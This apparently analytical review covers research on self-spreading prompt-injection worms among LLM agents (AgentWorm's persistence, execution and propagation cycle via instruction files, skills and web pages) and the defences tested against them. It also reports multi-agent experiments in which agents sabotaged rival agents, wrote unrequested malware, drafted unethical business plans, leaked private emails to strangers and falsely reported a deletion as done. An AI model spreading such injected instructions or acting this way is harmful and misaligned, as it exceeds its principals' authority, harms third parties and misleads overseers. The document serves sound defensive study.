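Cohen, Bitton and Nassi's Morris II attacked email assistants that store incoming messages and retrieve them when drafting new ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes how an assistant could retrieve the attacker's email, copy its instructions into a new message and add private details from other emails. In a chain of 20 steps, this worked almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the success rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers ran the tests on email programs they had built themselves, and in some of them a person had to send the draft.

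Lee and Tiwari's Prompt Infection did not need email to spread. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, credit it with showing that malicious instructions can pass directly from one model to another in a group of agents. They add that the infection did not last from one session to the next, so restarting the agents would have removed it.

### How AgentWorm spreads

*AgentWorm*, the source of the success rates used in the earlier projection for 40,000 agents, describes a worm that survives restarts. The researchers ran several unmodified OpenClaw agents on an isolated network. Each agent had its own files and could communicate with the others only through a relay that imitated a messaging channel. The worm has a three-step cycle.

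1. *Persistence.* An agent that already has the worm sends another agent what looks like routine set-up advice. The second agent adds the text to the instruction file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session.
2. *Execution.* In the next session, the model reads the text as part of its standing instructions and carries out the attacker's task.
3. *Propagation.* The text also tells the agent to pass the worm on in shared channels, where other agents read it.

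The worm does not exploit a software bug, and its messages don't look like a typical jailbreak. In a printed example, the receiving agent treats the request as ordinary set-up work in its reasoning. OpenClaw's default settings don't require a second check before the agent edits its own instructions.

The researchers tested three delivery routes: a web page, an installable skill and text sent directly in a message. They combined each route with each of three tasks: collecting information about the computer, using up its resources or fetching further commands from the attacker's website. They ran each combination 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. In each trial, the agents could make up to three attempts and exchange up to eight turns in each.

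A trial counted as a success only if all three steps worked. The researchers looked for the worm's keywords in the instruction file, restarted the agent and checked the disk for traces of the task. They then sent an ordinary request in a new channel to see whether the reply contained the worm.

### Results by model and route

The worm succeeded in 63% of trials overall. The table gives the rates for each model and route.

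| Model | Web page (%) | Skill (%) | Direct text (%) | All routes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66 | 91 | 96 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73 | 89 | 71 | 78 |
| GLM-5 | 39 | 90 | 39 | 56 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42 | 87 | 39 | 56 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37 | 53 | 31 | 40 |
| All models | 51 | 82 | 55 | 63 |

A model that resists attacks by one route may still be vulnerable to another. GLM-5 resisted most attacks by web page and direct text but let through 90% of those that came in a skill. Skills are supposed to contain instructions, so an agent has less reason to treat those instructions as an attack. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) reports that OpenClaw loads plug-ins without strictly checking their integrity.

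The skill route is a realistic threat. Matsuoka cites a survey that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 in two public registries, although it found no outbreak that spread by itself. But *AgentWorm* lists pre-installed skill packages among the scripted parts of the experiment. The 82% may therefore leave out the decision whether to install a stranger's skill, a step at which a careful agent or owner could stop the attack.

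Repeated attempts also raised the attacker's average success rate, from 46% of trials on the first attempt to 63% after up to three. If the attempts had been independent, GLM-5's first-attempt rate of 48% would have risen to 86%, but it reached only 56%, probably because a model that has refused once often refuses again.

The paper's figures show that success depended on the task, although the paper claims otherwise. Collecting information succeeded in 69% of trials and fetching remote commands in 57%. With 750 trials of each, that difference is too large to be due to chance. When GLM-5 was attacked by direct text, the rates were 62% and 16%. Some models evidently responded differently depending on the worm's instructions.

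Four of the five models tested were among the ten most used with OpenClaw on the model marketplace OpenRouter in March 2026. None of the five came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. We cannot infer from these results how today's most capable models would respond.

The researchers also followed the worm from agent to agent for up to five hops, with 30 chains for each route. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct text. With direct text, each agent's model generates the message again, and the wording weakens with each hop, even though the worm made agents compare their copies with the original. For instance, an order from a coordinator becomes a suggestion from a colleague.

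In this experiment, skills and web pages avoid this decay because every agent fetches the same file. But if defenders took down the page or skill, they would stop new infections by that route, whereas direct text has no central copy to remove.

### Agents that pass the worm on without doing harm

An agent can refuse the attacker's task and still spread the worm. Kimi-K2.5 stored the worm in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but carried out the task in only 48%, because it often blocked the dangerous command. It completed all three steps in 40% of trials. In another 15%, it passed the worm on even though at least one earlier step had failed, almost certainly the task. *AgentWorm* calls such agents asymptomatic carriers. Similarly, some agents in the image simulations kept sending the attack image without writing the harmful sentence.

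When commands were restricted, nearly every agent that stored the worm passed it on without executing it. OpenClaw lets owners limit the agent to a list of approved commands or disable the command line entirely. In tests with four of the models, these settings reduced execution from 71% to zero, so the overall success rate also fell to zero. The agents still stored the worm in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, compared with 79% and 76% without restrictions. Blocking commands did not protect the instruction file because OpenClaw edits files with a separate tool.

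A tester who examined one of these agents alone would probably judge it safe. The agent would receive the malicious message without running the harmful command, and its next post would do no damage because no other agent would read it. In a group, however, the post could reach an agent with fewer restrictions, which would then carry out the task. To catch this, a tester has to inspect the agent's instruction file and outgoing messages as well as its actions.

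Ignoring these carriers also underestimates spread. *AgentWorm* calculates its reproduction number by multiplying an assumed five contacts per cycle by the rate at which all three steps succeed. For Kimi-K2.5, this gives 2.0. But the worm can spread even if the task fails, so the 55% propagation rate is more suitable and gives 2.75.

Testing groups of agents separately can mislead in the same way. Matsuoka gives an example with invented numbers, in which one group is well connected and another is more isolated. Each carrier in the connected group creates, on average, 0.75 new carriers in its own group and 0.40 in the isolated group. Each carrier in the isolated group creates 0.45 in its own group and 0.55 in the connected group. The worm would die out in either group alone, but the reproduction number for the two groups together is 1.09, so it can keep spreading.

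### Transfer to other agent programs

The researchers adapted the skill route to Hermes Agent, a separate program from Nous Research, to see whether the attack depended on OpenClaw. With MiniMax-M2.5, the attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% by the same route on OpenClaw. Hermes scans new skills for suspicious patterns and blocked the original versions every time, but the reworded versions passed. It also loads a skill's full text only when the agent calls for it, which gave the worm fewer chances to run.

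The researchers conclude that the weakness comes from a common design rather than one program. The evidence supports this for closely related designs, since Hermes uses similar instruction files and can import OpenClaw set-ups. They did not test the web route on Hermes because it rejects the private network addresses used in the isolated testbed, so the result doesn't show that Hermes would resist a page on the public internet.

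Zha and Wang sent a worm between three open-source agent programs, whose names they withhold while the developers work on fixes. An automated analysis of the source code found 31 kinds of stored content that an attacker could use, 26 of which reach the model as part of the user's message rather than the system prompt. The worm mainly targeted content that the agent reads when it wakes on a schedule, similar to OpenClaw's heartbeat checklist. After the first message, it spread without further human action, over three hops within each program and three hops across programs.

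They report that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied 100% of the time, but they do not give the number of trials. They also report, without publishing the rates, that content was more effective in the user's message than in the system prompt. The study is good evidence that a worm can cross between programs, but it does not establish how often this would happen. Zha and Wang warn that a whole group of agents could be infected within minutes if the agents wake often. At OpenClaw's default interval, each newly infected agent could take up to half an hour to send the worm on.

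### Written rules, sandboxes and their adoption

Many owners try to protect their agents by adding warnings to the instruction files. *AgentWorm* tested three levels of warnings, all taken from advice in the OpenClaw community. General caution lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%. Adding a rule that outside content is data and not instructions lowered it to 53%. With a further rule against the agent changing its own files at a stranger's request, the rate was 37%.

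The weakness of this approach is that the warning and the worm end up in the same file. When they conflicted, the model usually followed the worm, whose instructions were more concrete. The second level did worse than the first against skills, at 75% compared with 65%. This difference may not need explaining, though the researchers try to explain it. With warnings in place, they ran only 20 trials for each route at each level, so the gap amounts to two trials.

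A sandbox stopped the attack in every trial with all four models. OpenClaw can run an agent's tools in a temporary container, where any changes to files disappear when the session ends. The worm could not reach the real instruction file, so all three steps failed. The sandbox is much more dependable than a written warning because it works even if the model does not recognise an attack.

However, it applies to worms that need to survive until the next session. Zha and Wang found that disabling file writing in one program stopped their worm from persisting but not from propagating. Only blocking both file writing and messaging stopped it entirely. A message that asks to be forwarded at once might therefore still pass through sandboxed agents. *AgentWorm* checked for propagation only in a new channel after the restart, so its test would not have detected this immediate forwarding.

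Few users seem to enable the sandbox, which Matsuoka notes is off by default according to OpenClaw's documentation. In April 2026, *AgentWorm* collected all the OpenClaw configuration files it could find in GitHub's public index. Of the 82 it could analyse, none enabled the sandbox and three restricted commands. Among the 36 files that were backups of owners' own settings, 29 required anyone connecting to the agent to authenticate, but this doesn't stop the worm because it arrives through a conversation the agent has already joined.

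These files are not a random sample of OpenClaw users. Many are templates, only 14 come from active deployments, and owners who publish their settings may be less careful than those who keep them private. Even in a random sample, finding no sandbox among the 50 backups and active deployments would be compatible with up to about 7% of owners using one. Still, the survey makes it unlikely that most owners used a sandbox.

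Inconvenience may be part of the reason. One owner reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands before switching to a weaker setting. A sandbox that discards every edit would presumably discard changes the owner wanted to keep. The researchers recommend turning the sandbox on by default, so that owners have to opt out.

### A defence that tracks where text came from

Zha and Wang propose a more selective defence, which they call RTW-A. It is meant to break a sequence of three events: untrusted text enters a file at time t_w, the model reads the file at t_r, and the agent takes a high-risk action at t_a, where t_w < t_r < t_a. The program that runs the agent labels all text from outside sources, along with anything the model writes after reading such text. It then enforces four rules:

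- The agent can never change its core instruction files.
- The program does not load a labelled file while the model can still take high-risk actions.
- Notes enter trusted long-term memory only if they fit a fixed format, which excludes commands and new rules.
- Once the model has read outside content, high-risk actions require approval or a fresh start.

Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete the sequence under these rules. The proof assumes that the program labels all untrusted text correctly and checks every relevant read and action. Given these assumptions, the conclusion follows almost directly from the rules, so the difficult part is building a program that does both. They tested the defence on one of their three programs and report that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They give no figures for the number of trials, how often the defence blocked legitimate work,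 or how much it slowed the agent.

The fourth rule could hinder groups of agents. Zha and Wang count messages from other agents as outside content and sending a message to another agent as a high-risk action. Taken literally, the rule prevents an agent that has read another agent's message from replying until somebody approves the reply or the program clears the agent's context. Zha and Wang say that ordinary work continued without disruption, but agents that need to converse with one another would be the hardest case.

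RTW-A could improve on the sandbox by preserving trusted changes to files and preventing an agent from immediately forwarding a worm. But developers would have to build RTW-A into their programs, whereas OpenClaw owners can already turn on the sandbox. The evidence for the sandbox is also better, covering four models and three delivery routes.

### How well security frameworks cover these threats

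Organisations that deploy agents often rely on published security frameworks, which list threats and recommend controls. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 of these frameworks. The researchers used generative AI to draft about 1,700 possible threats from a long technical description of agent systems. A certified professional did an initial review, and the researchers organised the threats into 193 items in nine categories. They scored each framework on every item, giving 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for indirect coverage and 3 for a specific countermeasure.

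The Agentic Security Initiative, from the software-security organisation OWASP, ranked first. It scored at least 2 on 65.3% of the items, but 3 on only 14.5%. Two other frameworks reached 62.2%, and the lowest-ranked covered 6.2%. Self-copying prompts belong to the trust exploitation category, where the average score across all frameworks was 1.37, the third lowest of the nine categories.

The abstract's claim that no framework covers the majority of any category contradicts the paper's own results. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, averaged 2.09 on the 34 trust-exploitation items. Because no score can exceed 3, at least 19 of those items, a majority, must have scored 2 or higher. The claim is more accurate for the average framework than for the best ones.

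The percentages also depend heavily on how Nguyen and colleagues divided up the threats. Their list contains many variants of similar problems and gives a speculative threat the same weight as one that researchers have demonstrated. They acknowledge that the items are plausible attacks and not necessarily confirmed vulnerabilities. Their descriptions of individual frameworks are more informative than the totals. For example, they found that the 2023 framework from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, contains no guidance on prompt injection or self-replicating prompts.

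*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) finds similar gaps in a separate OWASP guide. According to the paper, the guide treats a model's false statements as isolated events, although other agents may accept them and pass them on. The guide also omits the confusion that can arise when an agent works from text written by several agents with different roles.

Better coverage would not be enough if owners ignored the advice. In April 2024, guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners already recommended running models in sandboxed containers, as Nguyen and colleagues note. Two years later, the survey of OpenClaw configurations found no sandboxes.

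### What a testbed cannot tell about spread in the wild

*AgentWorm* shows that unmodified OpenClaw allows the whole cycle, but the 63% success rate was measured in a testbed where the agents had default settings, little other conversation to distract them and no people watching. The researchers expect the worm to spread more slowly on a busy channel, where other messages would compete for the model's attention, somebody might notice the strange request, and the messaging service might shorten or filter it. However, they used fixed message templates, and an attacker could keep rewriting the message until it worked better.

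Tests on an isolated network also cannot measure how often real agents contact one another or how quickly their owners clean them. In the paper's projection for 40,000 agents, with five contacts per cycle, the worm settles at 37% to 58% of agents, depending on the model, even if owners clean half the infected agents each cycle. With one contact per cycle and the same rate of cleaning, it dies out, assuming the average success rate. The project's usage data suggest that about 40,000 OpenClaw agents were active in April 2026, but they don't show how many shared a channel with strangers or with one another.

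Matsuoka warns against treating a chain of steps as an observed attack just because researchers have demonstrated each step separately. In the live trial by Shapira and colleagues, unsafe rules passed from one agent to another, but that is only one part of a worm's cycle. To estimate the risk to real users, researchers would need to measure how OpenClaw agents are connected and how often they accept instructions from one another in normal use.

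## Experiments on groups of agents with no attacker

A group of agents can do damage even when every instruction comes from an honest user. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) divide such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, according to whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two copies of GPT-3.5 that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one copy on the US convention of pulling over to the right and the other on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Either convention works if both drivers follow it. GPT-4 Vision looked at pictures of road scenes and described them to both copies. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models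 without the extra training. Because the researchers built in the mismatch, the result shows how much damage a mismatch can do, but not how often one would occur on real roads.

Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals end up with an outcome that could be better for at least one of them and worse for none. Overuse of a shared resource is a common example. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They sent up to 30 requests per second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

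In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete. Hammond and colleagues give pricing algorithms in German petrol retailing as a real case. Anthropic tested for collusion with three to eight agents that bought a product at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise their own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because competing sellers with identical costs should also end up with identical prices, close to cost. Anthropic does not report how far above cost the prices were. Agents can also cooperate when they are meant to be isolated. UA.News' *Anthropic study points to ethical risks of AI agent teams* reports that about 1,200 agents did so through an unauthorised message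 board.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, but they warn that greater ability could make conflict and collusion worse.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team based its main conflict experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Each run involved three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. The researchers asked all three to convert a Python program on a fourth machine, but gave each a different target language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs per model.

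With every model tested, the agents soon treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction. They began to protect their own work and sabotage the others' work. Some disabled the others' user accounts or wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped competing programs. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent disguised its script as a routine system monitor. Some of the sabotage involved what Anthropic describes as self-replicating malware, which nobody had asked the agents to write.

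The researchers sorted the runs into four outcomes: one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out; all but one gave up; all three agreed to a truce; or the conflict never ended. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

Agents made truces when they recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left apologies in files or in the notes attached to code changes, removed their sabotage, explained the problem and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a tournament to see which programming language made the program run fastest. The Rust agent's reasoning shows that it looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents then stopped following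 their users' instructions.

Some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 reached a truce only after one agent had locked the others out and then reversed the lockout, so a high truce rate does not mean that little went wrong. In the tournaments, the agents also settled a disagreement between users without consulting them. The results only partly support the warning by Hammond and colleagues that greater ability makes conflict worse. Mythos 5 almost always reached a truce in the end, but Anthropic found that more capable models could take forceful action more quickly.

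Anthropic reports no comparison with an agent working alone, which would have had no rival to sabotage. To test whether the sabotage depends on how the other two agents behave, Anthropic could replace them with a simple script that keeps undoing the first agent's changes.

The experiment did not use images. It also left out many features of an ordinary workplace, such as access rules that stop one worker from disabling another's account, and managers who notice that they have given contradictory orders. All three agents ran the same model, which may have made truces easier. In another Anthropic test, 18 of 30 identical agents independently chose the same name for their branch of a code repository. Agents this similar may be better at guessing one another's motives than agents from different companies.

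### Teams that met business goals at the expense of ethics

Agents with one shared goal can also produce results that a single agent would usually avoid. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a study by researchers from Anthropic, the Constellation Institute and the MATS research programme. It compared teams of agents with single agents running the same model on 12 simulated business tasks. Ten tasks asked for a consultant's proposal and drew on cases in which US agencies had penalised companies. The other two asked for software.

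The consultancy teams consisted of managers, specialists and interns, who exchanged emails until a communication director wrote the proposal. A single agent received a list of the same roles and was told to simulate a discussion among them. This control is useful because it gives the single agent some of the same prompting without dividing the work.

In one task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. Its most profitable customers were often poorer households and members of minority communities who kept refinancing their loans. In the printed examples, the single agent refused to target these customers and suggested fairer loans and financial education. The team of agents proposed to find customers through postcodes with household incomes below $45,000. When some of its agents raised ethical concerns, the team added a plan to prepare documents that would help defend the bank against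 regulators.

Seven language models from different companies graded the proposals. Their ethics rubric came from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave. On a scale from 1 to 7, single agents running Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams. Single agents refused more often, and refusals received high ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals.

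Crowdworkers also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. The models had given the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85. The human ratings confirm the direction of the gap but suggest that it is smaller. Only one person rated each proposal, so we don't know how much raters would have agreed.

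The evidence that teams were also better at business is weaker. Graders using the business rubric had to check that a proposal did not switch to a "more generic or ethical problem", and to reward the largest possible savings and the most aggressive timeline. An agent that replaced a harmful plan with a fair one would lose points even if the fair plan made good business sense.

#### The intensive-care task

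In the intensive-care task, the agents wrote a program that read text summaries of clinical records and decided which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About a quarter of the patients had sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The ethics score depended on the share of sepsis cases that a program missed when the researchers ran it on new patients, rather than on anyone's rating of its ethics. The business score depended on the average cost per patient.

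Most of the cheapest programs came from teams, and these also missed the most cases. With Opus 4.1, teams scored 0.154 lower than single agents on ethics and 0.163 higher on business, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

Missing a case of sepsis is serious, but the ethics score ignores unnecessary treatment, so a program that treats everybody gets a perfect score without distinguishing between patients. Treating everybody costs 8 units per patient. If discharging a patient costs 1 unit, a program that identified every case correctly would get the same ethics score for 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.75 units per patient. When Shen and colleagues repeated the task with Opus 4.5, 45 of the single-agent programs used a simple prompt that defaulted to treating everybody. Some of the single agents' advantage may therefore reflect caution rather than better judgement.

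#### How teams bypassed objections

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why the teams did worse. Agents with a broad role, which could see the whole proposal, raised ethical concerns by email. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, ignored those emails and later stopped including the objectors in their messages. They kept exchanging work with the agents willing to take part, so the agent that wrote the final proposal received mostly those agents' contributions, and the objections disappeared without any agent having to decide to overrule them.

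In the software tasks, agents were more likely to defer to one another. One task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself, but approved the strategy without mentioning the difference.

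In another run, one agent in a team promised in the documentation to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked misleading articles higher. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% of the single agent's. The contradiction looks more like a mix-up between two agents than a decision to mislead readers. Dividing the work can therefore weaken a safety requirement even if no agent sacrifices it for profit.

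The explanation is based on reading transcripts. Researchers could test it by giving the final writer every objection and measuring whether the proposals improve. The organisation's structure probably isn't the main cause, since results were broadly similar across 90 sampled consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and various structures.

#### Differences between models

The gap varied greatly from model to model. This table shows how much higher or lower teams scored than single agents, on scales from 0 to 1.

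| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendation | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Intensive care | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared in consultancy and intensive care but did not change in news recommendation. The intensive-care gap of 0.007 is doubtful, because the paper's appendix describes 38 programs by Opus 4.5 teams with ethics scores of 0.80 to 0.97, compared with about 1.0 for single agents. These scores imply a larger gap.

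Sonnet 4 showed a large gap, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini mostly showed none. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both conditions, so it had less room to get worse, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send correctly formatted emails. Anthropic has released several Claude models since Opus 4.5, and these results do not show whether teams of those models would behave the same way.

None of the tasks used images. The simulated firms also had no clients to object to a draft and no lawyers or doctors to review it. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the size of the gap does not show how often an ordinary business team would behave badly.

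### Why teams fall short of their best member

A team can also perform worse than one of its own members. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) from Stanford, Emory and Apple studied teams of four agents with no assigned roles. They had each agent answer alone, then let the team talk for four rounds and took a majority vote.

In one task from research on human teams, the agents ranked 15 items by their value for surviving a crash landing on the Moon. One agent, the expert, received NASA's reasoning about the items. The error score adds up how far each item is from its place in NASA's ranking, so lower is better. The expert alone had an average error of about 15, while its team had an error of about 25. Telling the team who the expert was made no difference, even though the others had instructions to start from the expert's ranking and avoid compromise.

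The problem came from mixing an expert with agents that knew less, not from the conversation itself. When all four agents had NASA's reasoning, the team's error was about 16, close to that of an expert alone. In one exchange, the expert explained why a heating unit should stay low in the ranking, and another agent proposed moving it partway up as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse on this task, and teams that deferred to the expert did better. The team's answer was decided by majority vote, so a correct expert had to persuade other agents.

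Pappu and colleagues also tried to find better instructions automatically. On the Moon task, the best prompt instructed agents to copy the expert exactly, which leaves a team little reason to hold a discussion. The prompt reduced the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, still above the expert's error of 13.6 when working alone.

Larger teams did worse relative to the expert in this task and two others. But the tendency to compromise may also protect a team. When Pappu and colleagues told one agent to sabotage the ranking, the team's result barely changed. No member had expert information in that test, so the teams did not have as much good advice to lose.

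#### What the 41.1% figure measures

The psychology tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models from 2024. Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different models, some of them much stronger, on 100 questions from each of five public benchmarks. The abstract reports that teams lose up to 41.1% on these benchmarks even when they know who the expert is, but the results in the paper's table differ from this account.

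| Benchmark | Best single model (%) | Team not told the expert (%) | Team told the expert (%) | Best member on each question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

The 41.1% comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where a team that did not know which member was the expert scored 28.0%. Pappu and colleagues compare that score with 47.5%, which a team would get if it followed the best-performing member on each question. No single member scored that highly overall. The 47.5% also includes lucky guesses, which even a sensible team could not have recognised as correct.

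When the researchers named the expert for each question, teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. This doesn't show that real teams would do so, because the researchers used the correct answers to identify the expert. When teams weren't told who the expert was, they scored within two points of the best single model on four benchmarks, a difference too small to interpret with 100 questions. Only the 10.5-point loss on MATH-500 suggests that discussion did much harm. The evidence that teams ignore a known expert therefore comes mainly from the psychology tasks, which used older models.

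Groups of newer models can still have trouble using information that only one member has. Anthropic divided facts among four agents so that the facts they all shared favoured the wrong one of two options, while the facts known to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the shared facts misled them. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Mythos 5's improvement fits the expectation that miscoordination declines with ability, but a user who could give all the facts to one agent would still do better without a group.

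Both studies included single-agent comparisons, and neither used images in these tests. The agents had no long-running work or history with one another. In practice, an agent could learn over several weeks which other agents to rely on for which subjects.

### A catalogue of failures in agent teams

Experiments with one kind of task cannot show which problems are most common in agent software. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in records of agents running in seven software frameworks. They used 150 records to define 14 kinds of failure, and human annotators largely agreed on how to apply them (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Their full dataset has more than 1,600 annotated records.

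*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares of three broad categories, based on a smaller set of just over 200 records:

- *Specification and system design, 41.8%.* An agent disobeys the task description, repeats a step or loses the conversation history.
- *Misalignment between agents, 36.9%.* An agent ignores what another has told it, restarts the conversation or fails to ask for clarification.
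- *Checking the result, 21.3%.* The agents do not verify the work adequately before they finish.

These are shares of the failures, not the chance that a task will fail, and they may differ in the full dataset. They also do not measure how much harm comes from interaction between agents. A single agent can misread its instructions, repeat a step or forget to check its work, so many failures in the first and last categories might also occur without a group. The records come from agents working in teams, and the catalogue does not pair each failure with a single agent's attempt at the same task.

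Anthropic's software experiments suggest that the problems in the middle category depend on how closely agents must work together. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few made it into the game, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were poor.

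Groups did better when their members could work independently. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, with a shared forum for comparing findings. In the parts of the code that both methods covered, the group found about as many flaws as agents working separately did with the same amount of computation. The game experiment shows how coordination changes with the model and group size, but it had no comparable single-agent run to show whether one agent would have built a better game. Neither experiment is reported to have used images.

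Agents can also fail together without a difficult task. In the live trial by Shapira and colleagues, two agents kept replying to each other. Such problems may be harder to spot when the agents belong to different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues studied systems in which the agents share a coordinator and a workspace. Some of their failure categories, such as a lost shared conversation history, do not apply when each agent keeps its own context. Other failures become possible, such as an agent never discovering that another owner's agent has the ability it needs. OpenClaw agents keep separate files and often serve different owners, so the percentages in Cemri and colleagues' catalogue are a poor guide to how they would fail.

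## A two-week live test of agents with email, chat and shell access

Shapira and colleagues tested six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in February 2026. Twenty AI researchers contacted the agents by email and on Discord. Some made ordinary requests, and others tried to break the agents. The agents had no fixed task, and the attacks were unscripted.

Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who controlled its machine. Ash and Flux belonged to Chris Wendler, one of the researchers. Jarvis worked for a fictional man named Danny, whose mailbox held made-up personal details.

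The researchers put no limits on the agents' use of tools and gave some agents administrator rights. In a later version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow OpenClaw's security advice against letting untrusted people message an agent directly. The trial therefore shows what can happen when owners ignore that advice.

### Failures that needed only one agent

The paper describes eleven main case studies. In seven of them, one person talking to one agent could have produced the same failure, so these cases do not count as interaction failures.

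Several agents obeyed people who had no authority over them. Doug and Mira ran commands and handled files for such people, provided the request did not look harmful. After a researcher complained that he was running out of time, Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the text of nine emails. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number in an email but revealed it, along with bank and medical details, when the researcher asked for whole emails.

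A researcher also got Ash to accept a false identity by changing their display name to "Chris". In a channel where Ash already distrusted the researcher, it noticed that the account's ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, Ash could not see the earlier conversation and accepted the name. On the researcher's orders, it overwrote its memory and persona files, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access. Agents of Chaos' *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), the project's record of memory edits, shows that the last saved copy of Ash's main memory file from the attack still held the researcher's version. Ash got its old name back in a separate session, but the record contains no rewrite of that file.

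Agents sometimes reported success when they had failed. Natalie Shapira asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret, but Ash had no tool for deleting single messages. With her approval, it reset its whole local email setup and said the secret was gone. Wendler could still see the email on the provider's website, and he had to reinstall the email software.

The other three cases also needed only one agent. One researcher used a real breach of his privacy to put moral pressure on Ash to delete names from its memory and promise to leave the server. Ten emails with large attachments disabled an agent's email server. Quinn's answers about Hong Kong politics repeatedly stopped with an "unknown error", which Shapira and colleagues attribute to the company that hosts Kimi K2.5.

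### The exchange that lasted an hour, not nine days

A non-owner told two agents, Ash and Flux, to respond whenever the other posted on Discord, giving their thoughts and asking another question. The first version of the paper reported that the conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Shapira and colleagues later checked the logs and corrected the duration to about one hour.

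The correction also changes the ending from one in which the conversation continued until the owner intervened to one in which the agents stopped it themselves by ending the scheduled jobs that relayed their messages. The case still shows that a stranger could use an owner's computing resources for a conversation with no set end, but it is no longer evidence that agents can get stuck in one for days.

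During that hour, the two agents designed a protocol for coordinating their work and saved it as a skill. Flux also created a background job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. The harm was wasted computation and a job that nobody had asked to run forever.

The conversation passes the test for interaction, since neither agent could have held it alone. However, the agents had instructions to keep replying, so the case does not show that agents start such loops by themselves. In an earlier incident, agents seemed to have done so, and Wendler shut Flux down to stop it, but a person turned out to have been prompting the agents every few messages.

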